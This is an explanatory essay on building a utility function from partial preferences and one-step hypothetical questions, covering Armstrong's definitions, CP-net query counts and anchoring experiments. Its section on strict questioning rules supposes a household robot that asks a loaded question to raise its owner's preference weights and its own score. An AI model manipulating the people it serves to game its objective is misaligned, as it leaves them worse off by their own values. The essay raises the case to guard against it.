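# Eliciting an agent's values with partial preferences and one-step hypothetical questions

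## What a partial preference is

A partial preference is a judgement that one of two situations is better, where the two differ in one respect. Someone holds a partial preference if they wish to be rich rather than poor, avoid an alley for fear of being mugged, or think a blunder would be worse with witnesses. The term comes from Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In posts from 2018 and 2019, he proposed that one could combine small judgements like these into an account of everything a person values, precise enough for an AI system to act on.

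Each judgement belongs to a mental model, the small picture of a situation that someone has in mind while thinking about it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of a person going to the cinema who would like a friend to come along. The model contains the film, the person, and the friend, who is either there or not. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting the judgement. The preference is partial in two senses, since the person has many others and the model covers only a small part of the world. We can't infer from it whether the person would want the same friend at a funeral.

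Everything that stays the same in both situations is the background. Armstrong's first formal definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, describes a world by a long list of numbers and splits the list in two: the foreground y, which the person is thinking about, and the background z. A partial preference is then a pair of foreground settings, y⁺ and y⁻, together with the judgement that

for every background z, the world (y⁺, z) is better than the world (y⁻, z).

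When someone is deciding whether to run or walk home, tiredness and the looks of passers-by are in the foreground. The GDP of Sweden and the number of deaths from malaria are in the background, and it does no harm if the person is quite wrong about them. But as Armstrong noticed, the background is irrelevant only within a reasonable range, which people leave unstated. If malaria had just killed nearly everyone on Earth, that would affect how fast the person went home.

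Armstrong revised the definition twice in 2019, because a single pair of settings cannot express a preference such as "one more person is better", which applies at every population size. His second definition used preorders, rankings that may contain ties and leave some outcomes uncompared, but these allowed too many structures. The third definition, in *Toy model piece #4*, keeps the original idea of a single change. A rule l pairs each world x in some set with a world l(x), and the preference is that x is better than l(x) for every x in the set. For someone who prefers a chocolate ice-cream to a kick in the groin, l replaces the ice-cream with the kick. For the population preference, l removes one person, and applying it repeatedly produces a chain of worlds. Armstrong gives the worlds in each chain evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so in a chain of five worlds, with zero to four people,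 each extra person adds a quarter. If a chain loops back on itself, all the worlds on it get the same value.

A partial preference also has a weight, which is its strength relative to the person's other preferences. The weight matters when two preferences conflict, as when someone wants to be thin and also wants the cake on the table. Armstrong's aim was to combine the weighted preferences into a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. He does not think that people have utility functions, but he wants to build one for stability, because preferences that form a loop drift with circumstances and a utility function cannot contain a loop. For example, a person who would trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse will end up with a dessert that depends on the order of the offers.

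### Why behaviour is not enough

An obvious alternative to asking people what they want is to infer it from what they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. But people make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both a person's goals and how well the person pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can separate the two. They represent a person by a reward function R, which scores the available actions in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even if the observer knows the person's whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every state, the observer still has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because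 there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

Suppose Ana takes tea whenever she has a choice between tea and coffee. On one account, tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, and she picks whatever is worth most. On another, tea is worth −1 and coffee 0, and she has a bias that makes her pick whatever is worth least. On a third, she values neither and takes tea out of habit. All three accounts predict that she will take tea every time, so watching her for another year would give no grounds for choosing between them. Yet a helpful machine that adopted the second account would always bring her coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify this risk using a theorem from Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the machine does, some reward function fits everything it has observed and makes its shortfall from the best achievable result at least half the worst possible shortfall.

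Scientists usually resolve this kind of difficulty by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and found that preferring simple explanations does not help here. Reversing the sign of both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra characters, so the perverse account of Ana is about as short as the sensible one. The habit account is close to the shortest possible, since it contains little beyond the policy itself. A sensible account of a real person has to contain much more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

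That last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A person's real goals and biases could be very complicated and still be the shortest description of that person's behaviour. A similar argument would also count against finding the laws of physics by looking for simple ones, which most people would take as a reason to distrust the argument. The sign reversal does not depend on this step, however, and is enough of a problem by itself, because an observer who cannot tell a goal from its exact opposite has learned nothing that would help in serving it.

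People often infer each other's wishes, and they mostly get them right. For this reason, Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, denied that the result amounts to radical scepticism. On his view, people manage because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and these assumptions do not come from observation alone. A machine would need to be given some of them, but how many is an open question. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples ("this is a bias") would be enough for a machine to make sense of psychology papers and novels and learn the rest from those. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that a few examples are never enough to distinguish them. The moral preference for purity, for example, reuses part of the emotion of disgust.

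### The assumption behind the method

Armstrong assumes that a person's preferences are the judgements in their mental models. The impossibility result does not rule this out, because mental models are part of the process that produces behaviour, and someone who observes only behaviour never sees them. Lying gives the idea some intuitive support. People who lie in court or in politics about what they want generally know they are lying, because they know their words differ from what they picture as the better option.

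However, identifying preferences with these judgements is a normative assumption. It is a decision about what counts as a preference, and no observation could establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is, unless one adds a further premise. A drawback of the assumption is that two agents that behave identically in every possible situation can have different preferences, if they arrive at their behaviour through different models.

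Using people's answers as evidence requires a second assumption, that under suitable conditions people report what is in their models. This is needed because an answer is also behaviour, and a sceptic could treat it as just a noise the person makes on hearing a question. The assumption is much more ordinary than the first, and experiments can test it to some extent.

Some critics make a more basic objection, that nothing in the mind is a preference. A robot's program might have no part that could be called a preference, in which case the word would be an observer's summary of the whole program. The same may be true of brains. A person who has never compared tea with coffee may have no model of the choice until asked, and the model they then form may depend on how the question was phrased. Kanwal and Tran draw on psychology and behavioural economics to argue similarly that preferences have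 layers and take shape through interaction, so it is a mistake to treat them as fixed targets.

Armstrong grants a good part of this. He thinks one synthesises the utility function from the pieces rather than discovering it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he denied that there is any "true essence of human value" to be reached. But he does not accept that the pieces are arbitrary. Although we choose what to call a preference, what goes on in the model is a matter of fact. If someone claims that a certain pattern in a person's brain activity stands for hunger, but the pattern turns up only when the person is having sex, anyone with the data can see that the claim is wrong.

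This seems a fair reply, but it leaves Armstrong without a true utility function to compare his result with, so he has to use a looser standard. He wants the synthesis to be adequate, meaning that it avoids disasters and stays fairly close to the preferences the person started with. He is wary of the more philosophical ideal of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their preferences and principles until everything agrees. The easiest way to reach agreement is to have very few preferences, and he thinks losing valuable ones is a worse risk than keeping some that conflict.

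Other critics accept that people have preferences but doubt that preferences capture values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that they miss the "thick semantic content" of values, which words like "loyal" or "cruel" carry when they describe and judge at once. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports growing doubt among philosophers that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. The cinema-goer might want the friend there out of loyalty or out of dread of sitting alone, and the choice alone would look the same either way. Partial preferences do somewhat better because the model behind the judgement, unlike a weight by itself, may well contain the reason.

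### The 2019 agenda and what came after

Armstrong brought these ideas together in a research agenda in June 2019. Its goal was an AI system that is motivated to do what a person wants, rather than one that is safe only because its designers have restricted what it can do. He gave the agenda a 10% chance or slightly better of working, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would be very useful to other approaches. The first part of the work was to identify people's internal models and the partial preferences in them, and the second was to combine those preferences. The second part needed default rules, which a person's meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting them to be consistent) could override. According to Armstrong, people had strong opinions about the second part, but the first was more important and would depend heavily on neuroscience.

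*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic reply, raised the same issue. It asked how much of the difficulty is hidden in eliciting the partial preferences, which requires extracting the model behind a comparison as well as the comparison itself. The reply also likened the agenda to early work on image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand and eventually lost out to bigger models with more computing power.

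Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thought only the last was really hard to handle. Most people, for example, have never considered a race of people bred to want to be slaves. They have no partial preference about it, and their usual intuitions about slavery and consent conflict. His later work addressed this problem. By September 2022 he had left Oxford for a company called Aligned AI and was working on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. One test case used pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. A system that learns from these has to work out what the label could refer to when it sees a frowning face with "happy" written across it. Armstrong still used the idea of partial preferences, describing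 people as having pieces of values defined across many environments, but he considered it an open, experimental question whether to start from those pieces or from the meta-preferences.

### The procedure in outline

Nobody can yet read mental models directly from a brain, so the practical substitute is to ask people questions. The researcher chooses pairs of outcomes that differ in only one feature and asks a one-step hypothetical question about each pair. *Simple and composite partial preferences* describes such a hypothetical as a brief account of a situation that leads the person to model it and reach a preference. The question should change the person as little as possible. The researcher repeats it in different words, uses all the answers to estimate the strength of the preference, and then looks for the utility function whose differences between outcomes best fit those strengths. Finally,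 the researcher compares the results with what the person actually does. Given the impossibility result, behaviour cannot prove the utility function right, but it can show that a person's answers poorly match their actions. The same steps would work for a language model, or for a robot with a few simple sorting goals.

One answer per question would not be enough, because the answer depends on how the question is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig as evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Suppose five wordings of one question produce strengths of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and five wordings of another produce 1, 2, 6, 10 and 11. The mean weight, or average reported strength, is 6 in both cases. The standard deviation, which measures the spread around that average, is about 0.7 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.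 If only the means were used, both preferences would influence the utility function equally, even though the strength of the second depends almost entirely on the wording.

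## Choosing pairs of outcomes that differ in one change

The first step is to choose pairs of outcomes to ask about. Everyday decisions make poor pairs because their options usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice alone doesn't show whether the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, as most people would guess, or picked Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet.

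People dismiss alphabetical order as a reason for a choice without noticing. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of choice, treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. It describes each option with a list of numbers and assigns a weight to each position in the list. The difference between the two options at each position is multiplied by that position's weight, and the sum of these products determines how likely the person is to choose the first option. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each option with 4,096 numbers, so a single choice gives one piece of evidence about 4,096 unknown weights.

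In a single-change comparison, the two outcomes differ in only one way. Suppose the student compares Brown with an imaginary Brown that is identical except that it teaches in lecture halls of 400. If the student prefers the real Brown, the obvious explanation is class size, the only difference between them.

We can also infer values from ordinary choices, given enough of them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2025) describes a way to do this for people's choices between two chatbot responses. An algorithm finds features in which the responses differ, such as the use of emojis, and a regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being chosen. Relabelling the harmful examples that the method helped identify in one dataset improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. But regression cannot separate the effects of features that always occur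 together. If the responses with emojis are always the short ones, and vice versa, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, so +3 for emojis and −1 for brevity fits as well as +1 for each.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reduce the number of possible reasons instead. They have a language model list reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. They then estimate weights for those dimensions only. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this method predicted further choices better than using random dimensions did. Letting participants see and correct what the model had inferred from each choice sometimes improved the predictions further. Methods like these make sense when the choices already exist, but a researcher who is free to write the questions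 can avoid the problem from the start.

Single-change pairs are probably easier to answer, too. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that choosing between two laptops may overwhelm a buyer if each has a nice feature that the other lacks, but is much easier if the laptops differ in only one feature. People also talk about their preferences in this way. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant a square table of about the same height, wood, finish and price.

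Keeping everything else the same can be hard because people may infer differences that the question doesn't state. A buyer who sees two identical laptops at different prices may suspect that the cheaper one is faulty, and the laptops then differ in both price and condition in the buyer's mental model. Everything except the price has to stay the same in that model, so the question may need to explain why one laptop is cheaper.

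### Three definitions of a single change

Armstrong's three definitions differ in which worlds a partial preference can compare. In the first, the two foreground settings y⁺ and y⁻ are fixed, so each background z gives exactly one pair of worlds, and a single preference cannot rank three worlds in order. It therefore cannot express a simple thought like "the more people smile, the better the world is". That would require one preference for three smiling people over two and another for two over one, although the person has only one idea in mind.

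The second definition allowed longer rankings by making a partial preference a preorder on worlds. A preorder is a relation ≤ with two properties: every world satisfies w ≤ w, and if u ≤ v and v ≤ w, then u ≤ w. Writing (n, z) for the world with n smiling people and background z, the preference about smiling becomes

(n, z) ≤ (m, z) whenever n ≤ m,

and worlds with different backgrounds remain uncompared. For each background this gives a simple chain. Armstrong assigned the worlds in a chain evenly spaced utilities centred on zero, so a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. But preorders can also branch, with two worlds both below a third and no ranking between them, and they can contain loops. To cover every case, Armstrong had to merge the worlds in each loop into one and then solve an optimisation problem to space out the rest. That is a lot of machinery for structures that he expected to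 come up very rarely.

A reader also noticed that the utilities depended on how finely one divided up the worlds. Suppose someone ranks A < B < C < D and, separately, X < Y < Z. The first chain gets utilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the second gets −2, 0 and 2, so D has a higher utility than Z. If we add two worlds that differ from X by the position of a single atom and are very slightly worse, the second chain has five worlds, with utilities from −4 to 4, and Z has a higher utility than D. Armstrong replied that all the comparisons within one partial preference should be equally strong. The trivial differences between the copies of X would then form a separate preference with a very low weight. This solves the problem as long as whoever draws up the pairs can tell which steps are about equal.

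The third definition returns to single changes but allows them to repeat. The rule l, which pairs each world x with a worse world l(x), is injective, so it never sends two different worlds to the same one. Each world therefore has at most one world directly above it and one directly below, and every world that the preference covers lies on either a chain or a cycle. For "n+1 people is better than n", a chain ends when there is nobody left to remove. Values on every chain run from 0 to 1, so one more person is worth 1/4 on a chain that goes up to four people but only 1/1,000 on one that goes up to 1,000, and the preference itself gives no way to compare those two numbers.

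The map l also avoids combinations that make no sense. Armstrong imagines an idyllic village that might hold thousands of people, an Earth that might hold trillions, and a civilisation among the stars that might hold far more. If population were a foreground variable that could take any value with any background, the possible worlds would have to include an idyllic village of 10²⁰ people. The map only has to remove people from worlds that could exist. Anyone choosing pairs should likewise check that the outcome still makes sense after the change.

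Removing people can never lead back to the starting point, but some changes can. Armstrong's example is the opinion that Australia's cities get nicer going clockwise along the coast. Darwin is then nicer than Perth, Brisbane is nicer than Darwin, and so on through Sydney, Melbourne and Adelaide to Perth, which would have to be nicer than itself. All six cities get the same value, as outcomes on any loop do. This is a reasonable default, but the equal values don't mean the person is indifferent, since they had six definite opinions about which city is nicer.

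### How many questions it takes

Computer scientists had worked on a similar idea well before Armstrong, who noticed the resemblance. In a conditional preference network, or CP-net, each feature has a table showing which values the person prefers, all else being equal, and these preferences can depend on other features. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, but wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These preferences are enough to rank all four dinners. From best to worst, they are fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white, and each differs from the next in only one item.

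In this literature, a swap is a pair of outcomes that differ in one feature, and a swap query asks which of the two the person prefers, but not how strongly. Alanazi and colleagues note that the answers to all possible swap queries completely determine a CP-net, so other pairs are unnecessary. They then calculated how many queries a researcher needs. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, but a researcher can need far fewer queries than that, depending on how much the features interact.

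| How preferences depend on other features | Queries for n features | Queries for 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | n | 10 |
| Each depends on at most one other feature | at most 2n + e·log₂(n), where e is the number of dependencies | about 50 |
| Each may depend on any number of others | n·2ⁿ⁻¹ in the worst case | 5,120 |

The figure of 50 comes from a procedure in which the researcher asks about each feature twice, once with all the other features absent and once with all of them present. If the answers agree, the preference doesn't depend on the other features. If they conflict, it depends on one of them, which the researcher finds by repeated halving. The researcher changes half of the candidates, asks again, and keeps whichever half contains the cause, until one candidate is left. With eight candidates, this takes three more questions.

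The procedure can fail if a preference depends on two other features. Boutilier and colleagues describe someone choosing a shirt to go with a jacket and trousers, each black or white. If the jacket and trousers match, the person wants a red shirt, because a white one would make the outfit too colourless. If they don't match, the person wants a white shirt, because a red one would be too flashy. A researcher who asks about the shirt with both garments black, and then with both white, will hear "red" twice and wrongly conclude that the rest of the outfit doesn't matter.

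To catch such cases, Alanazi and colleagues use sets of backgrounds in which every pair of the other features appears in all four combinations. With three other features, four backgrounds are enough: one with none of the three present, and one for each way of having exactly two of them. The worst case takes 5,120 queries, one for every possible swap, because no question can be safely skipped if any preference might depend on everything else.

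People also make mistakes, and repeating a question won't help if someone gives the same wrong answer every time. Asking about the same feature against other backgrounds might. With ten features, a preference that depends on two of the others applies in 128 swaps, so the correct answers can outweigh a few wrong ones. If it depends on all nine others, it applies in only one swap, so there are no other answers to correct a wrong one.

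In an acyclic CP-net, no series of dependencies leads back to where it began. Koriche and Zanuttini proved in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries* that a researcher cannot learn these networks only by showing people a full summary of their preferences and asking whether it is right. Adding swap queries makes learning possible, and the number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. However, Alanazi and colleagues doubt that ordinary users could check such a summary. Without it, a researcher has to ask about every feature at least once.

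### Trade-offs between features

A CP-net contains only orderings, so it lacks information that no number of swap queries can provide. Suppose two tenants are looking for a flat. Let a be 1 if the flat has a balcony and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if it is near a park and 0 if not. One tenant's utility function is U = 3a + 2b and the other's is U = 2a + 3b.

| Flat (a, b) | U = 3a + 2b | U = 2a + 3b |
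|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) neither | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) balcony only | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1) park only | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1) both | 5 | 5 |

The two tenants agree on all four single-change pairs. Both want a balcony whether or not there is a park, and both want a park whether or not there is a balcony. But if the only flats available are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one tenant will take the balcony and the other the park. Boutilier and colleagues recognise that separate preferences about two features identify the best and worst combinations, but don't settle which of the other two to take when the best is unavailable.

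Asking the tenant to compare (1, 0) and (0, 1) reveals only which preference is stronger, because the question involves two changes and the tenant has to weigh one preference against the other. A tenant with U = 30a + 2b would give the same answer as one with U = 3a + 2b.

The alternative is to keep changing one thing at a time but also ask how strong each preference is. If a tenant whose preferences don't interact reports 3 for the balcony and 2 for the park, those numbers determine the utilities of all four flats once one flat is assigned an arbitrary utility. Armstrong's weights therefore contain information that a CP-net lacks. They are also harder to obtain, because people generally find it easier to choose between two things than to put a number on the difference.

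Even knowing the strength of each preference settles a trade-off only if a series of comparisons connects the two outcomes. In *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong calls two worlds linked if a partial preference compares them directly or a series of such comparisons connects them. Within a linked group, giving one world a utility fixes the rest. But if the only preferences are A over C and B over D, they don't determine whether A is better than B. By default, Armstrong gives every linked group the same average utility.

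This default can go badly wrong, as a reader of an earlier version pointed out. Suppose a person prefers more social connection when everyone has enough food, water and shelter, and would rather be in a country with a good safety net when living in extreme poverty. No comparison links the comfortable worlds to the poor ones, so the two groups come out equally good on average. Armstrong responded by adding a preference for having one's needs met over extreme poverty. A list of pairs therefore has to include some that connect the groups, even if the answers seem too obvious to ask for.

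### When one feature changes the value of another

The tenants wanted a balcony equally strongly with or without a park, but the strength of many preferences depends on what else is true of the outcome. Suppose the cinema-goer from the previous section has two friends, Tom and Sam, who have quarrelled. Let a be 1 if Tom comes and b be 1 if Sam comes, and let U = a + b − 3ab. Going alone is worth 0, going with one friend is worth 1, and going with both is worth −1. Adding Tom is therefore worth +1 when Sam is absent and −2 when Sam is present.

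The question "Would you like Tom to come?" doesn't specify whether Sam will be there. The person answers −2 when the phrasing makes them picture Sam there, and +1 otherwise. If half of the phrasings have this effect, the mean weight over many answers is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The person then seems to mildly dislike Tom's company and to answer erratically, even though they have two clear, stable preferences. The mean also depends on the choice of phrasings. If only a quarter of them make the person picture Sam there, the mean becomes +0.25, and the person seems to like having Tom along.

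The researcher can fix this by stating in each question whether Sam is coming. The answers are then always +1 when he is absent and −2 when he is present. If the wording alone had caused the variation, the answers would still vary within each group. The difference between the two means, −2 − 1 = −3, equals the coefficient of ab in the utility function. So single-change comparisons can measure interactions, provided that the researcher deliberately varies the background and records the strengths.

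Armstrong's first definition fits the case of Tom and Sam poorly, because it requires the same judgement to hold for every background within a reasonable range, and Sam's presence is well within that range. The third definition fits better, because it allows two preferences that cover different worlds. In the first preference, l removes Tom from worlds without Sam, and in the second, l adds Tom to worlds with Sam.

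An acyclic CP-net cannot represent this case, because the preference about each friend depends on whether the other comes. Boutilier and colleagues set cyclic networks aside, partly because some are inconsistent and partly because they found it hard to think of sensible examples in many domains, though the case of Tom and Sam seems sensible. They mention merging the features as one solution, so that "who comes" becomes a single feature with four values. This works well for two friends, but merging many features would bring back the long list of outcomes that CP-nets avoid.

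Political scientists call preferences like these nonseparable. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy, 2001) reports two survey experiments in which such preferences explained why people's answers changed with the order of the questions, while political knowledge, party and ideology did not. Presumably a question about one issue brings it to mind, and people then take it into account when they answer the next. Such preferences also seem to be common. In a telephone survey for a companion paper, *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*, Lacy found that many of a random sample of residents of Franklin County, Ohio, had them on a wide range of issues. Some survey answers may therefore be unstable because they depend on something the question left out, even though the respondents know what they want.

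Moral judgements may behave similarly. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) analyses the moral vocabulary in posts that combine different topics, and concludes that the presence of one topic can change the importance of the reasons raised by another. This evidence is indirect because it comes from word counts, not from asking the writers to compare two versions of a dilemma that differed in one respect.

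Contradictory answers can help to locate an interaction. The algorithm in *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* responds to inconsistencies by searching for features on which the other preferences might depend. But a thorough search requires many measurements. If ten features don't interact, a researcher has 10 weights to measure. If any two may interact, there are 45 more, and the researcher can measure all 55 with single changes, ten made with every other feature absent and 45 with exactly one other feature present. If any combination of features may matter, the number of weights rises to 1,023, and the researcher has to measure each one with several phrasings of the question. In practice, the researcher has to guess which features are likely to interact, mention those in the question, and leave the rest unstated.

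## Asking the question without changing the answer

Once the researcher has chosen a pair of outcomes, someone has to think about them before the researcher can record a judgement. People have very few preferences in mind at any moment. A person writing an essay isn't thinking about politics, personal safety or music, but could answer a question about any of these at once. Armstrong's post *One-step hypothetical preferences* compares this to a translator's knowledge of a language, much of which comes to mind only when there is a sentence to translate. However, a question that brings a preference to mind may also change it.

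### The definition

Armstrong starts with a mental model M, which contains properties that can each take several values. A state s gives values to some of the properties and leaves the rest open. The person's judgement J takes two states and returns a number, with

J(s, s′) > 0 if s seems better than s′, and J(s′, s) = −J(s, s′).

The size of the number is the weight of the preference. J has no value for most pairs of states, because the person isn't comparing them. In Armstrong's example, someone is thinking about friends who are having an affair and another friend who is wrong about who is involved. If they value honesty, they may think this is worse than the same situation with that friend knowing the truth.

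A hypothetical is any short event that makes the person use a model and judge something in it. It could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. The person doesn't have to reply, only to think. If H is the set of short hypotheticals that could occur within some period, such as a week, there is a map

f(h) = (M, J) for each h in H,

which gives the model and judgement that h would produce if it came first in that period.

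Suppose Maya is wondering whether to get a dog. If a friend asks and mentions walks in the park, she pictures the walks and prefers having a dog, with a weight of 4. If her sister asks and mentions vet bills, Maya pictures the bills and prefers not having one, with a weight of 2. The map contains both answers, +4 and −2. But if the sister asks just after the friend, Maya pictures the walks and the bills together and may answer +1, which neither question would have produced by itself.

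So the map treats every question as the first, but a real researcher can ask Maya only one first question a week. Armstrong accepts that nobody could measure the whole map, and would have an AI estimate it. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), which is about pricing a small violin, he guesses that a questioner would get one or two answers before the person's attitude changed. He suggests learning how the person reacts to questions in general and using those patterns to correct a single answer. With a language model the problem mostly disappears, because a researcher can start a new conversation for each question.

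### Why the rules are strict

The hypothetical has to be short because a long description can persuade the person being asked. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable because it takes the person out of their immediate surroundings in one step, but ten pages on the beauty of life in orbit would not be. The period has to be short because preferences drift, but long enough to capture more than a passing mood. The question has to come first because earlier questions affect later answers, as they did with Maya.

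These rules also protect against a questioner who gains from particular answers. Imagine a household robot that scores each job by multiplying the amount it does by the weight its owner gives that job. In a day it can either tidy ten rooms or cook two meals. The owner gives a weight of 1 to a tidy room and 6 to a meal, so the robot can score 10 by tidying or 12 by cooking, and it cooks. Suppose the robot can first ask, "Wouldn't your guests be horrified by this mess?", and that this raises the weight of a tidy room to 3. Tidying then scores 30, so the robot tidies and more than doubles its score, even though the day is worse by the owner's original preferences.

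Longer conversations give such a questioner more opportunities, and Armstrong expects more interaction to allow more extreme preferences. But the robot needed only one short question, so keeping the conversation short is not enough. The questioner must also have no stake in the answers, or at least no freedom to choose the wording after seeing which wordings produce favorable answers. A researcher could remove that freedom by fixing the list of phrasings in advance.

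The rules still allow questions about things the person has never considered. Armstrong thinks these are very valuable, and gives the example of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. He describes asking such questions as the first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong's version is much more modest, because the person stays exactly as they are and considers one new problem.

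### Simple and composite answers

A short question can still set off a long chain of reasoning. During the 2019 Notre-Dame fire, flames threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Armstrong imagines that ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10% chance that all ten would die, and asks whether they should go.

His own answer took two paragraphs of reasoning. He doubted that the relic was genuine but valued it as a medieval object, and he cared that millions of people might enjoy it in future. He also gave some weight to the feelings of religious and French people. Against this, he treated a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death and considered how many years of life a young firefighter would lose, though he noted that firefighters accept such risks. He decided that the relic wasn't worth the risk, but said he would change his mind if the risk were lower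 or the relic more valuable.

This is a composite preference, because he reached it by weighing several partial preferences. Someone else might think that no object is worth a human life, or that ten lives are a small sacrifice for something millions have worshipped. Each of those is a simple preference, a single comparison within one model.

The difference matters when the researcher adds up the weights. Suppose someone's judgement consists of +2 for the relic's history, +1 for the worshippers and −5 for the lives at risk, which makes −2 overall. If the researcher records the overall answer as a fourth preference, the total becomes −4, because this counts each consideration twice. Armstrong therefore treats a composite answer as a source of partial preferences but not as a partial preference itself. The reasoning that connects the composite answer to the partial preferences is a meta-preference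 about what to take into account.

You can't tell from the answer alone which kind it is, since Armstrong and the person who thinks no object is worth a life both say no. A questioner could tell them apart by changing the details one at a time. The table compares a person who follows that simple rule with one who weighs the considerations and thinks the relic is worth half a life.

| Version of the question | Average deaths | "No object is worth a life" | Weighs the relic against the risk |
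|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that all ten die | 1 | Don't go | Don't go |
| 1% chance that all ten die | 0.1 | Don't go | Go |
| 10% chance, but a relic worth two lives to the second person | 1 | Don't go | Go |

An answer that changes with several details is probably composite, and the researcher should ask about each detail in its own single-change comparison. The test isn't conclusive, because the strength of a simple preference can also depend on the background, as it did for the cinema-goer whose friends had quarrelled. The test also takes several questions, which the researcher must spread over different weeks or people. A quicker check is to ask people for their reasons after they answer. If they say "on the other hand", they were weighing things up, although people may make up reasons afterwards.

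### Does the question create the preference?

The main objection to this approach is that a person may have no preference until someone asks about it. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that he could answer the question about Neanderthals at random and later find reasons why his answer must have been right. It would then be unclear whether the hypothetical had revealed a hidden preference or forced him to invent one.

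Armstrong replied that it was "a bit of both". He expects answers to unfamiliar questions to contradict each other more often than answers to ordinary ones, but not to be completely random. He also thinks the later rationalising doesn't matter, because every hypothetical in his map comes first and nothing follows it. That is true of the map but not of any real series of questions, and it doesn't address the possibility that the first answer was arbitrary.

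In January 2020, Armstrong gave an example that rather supports the objection. He ranked the main Star Wars films and found that most of the order hadn't existed until he worked it out. He was sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* was the best and *The Phantom Menace* the worst. *Rogue One* could have gone almost anywhere, because it ranked high if he thought about the cost of war and low if he thought about emotional arcs. He also favoured arguments he could defend, because he knew other people would read the list. He really liked *The Rise of Skywalker* but didn't feel he could justify putting it above *A New Hope*, so he ranked them equal. Armstrong took this as evidence for his view that one constructs a person's preference ordering and could have constructed a different one. He thought an AI could do this more systematically by considering many moods and criteria, whereas he had used the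 first that came to mind.

Experiments have found something similar with prices. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which they preferred even though they had little idea how much either was worth to them.

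Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. If a bottle of wine seems worth between $5 and $30 to someone, they might or might not buy it at $25. But once they have agreed to pay $25, they will be willing to pay more for a better bottle. The first answer is partly arbitrary, but later ones are consistent with it.

Another of their experiments shows how much the first answer matters. Ninety students heard an unpleasant noise and stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some priced the shortest duration first and others the longest.

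| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The middle question was identical for both groups, but one group wanted about 50% more than the other. This supports Armstrong's rule that only first answers count. First answers are free from the influence of earlier ones, but they were also the least sensitive to the length of the noise. The two groups' opening prices were $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600, a difference of only $1.38 for a noise six times as long. Within each group, the same change in length made a difference of more than $3.

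Single-change comparisons partly avoid this problem, because they put both outcomes in one question. The person can compare the long noise with the short one without pricing either. The direction of the preference should be fairly reliable, and Ariely and colleagues found some evidence that it is. The students' social security numbers changed the price they put on the noise, but not where they ranked it in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream.

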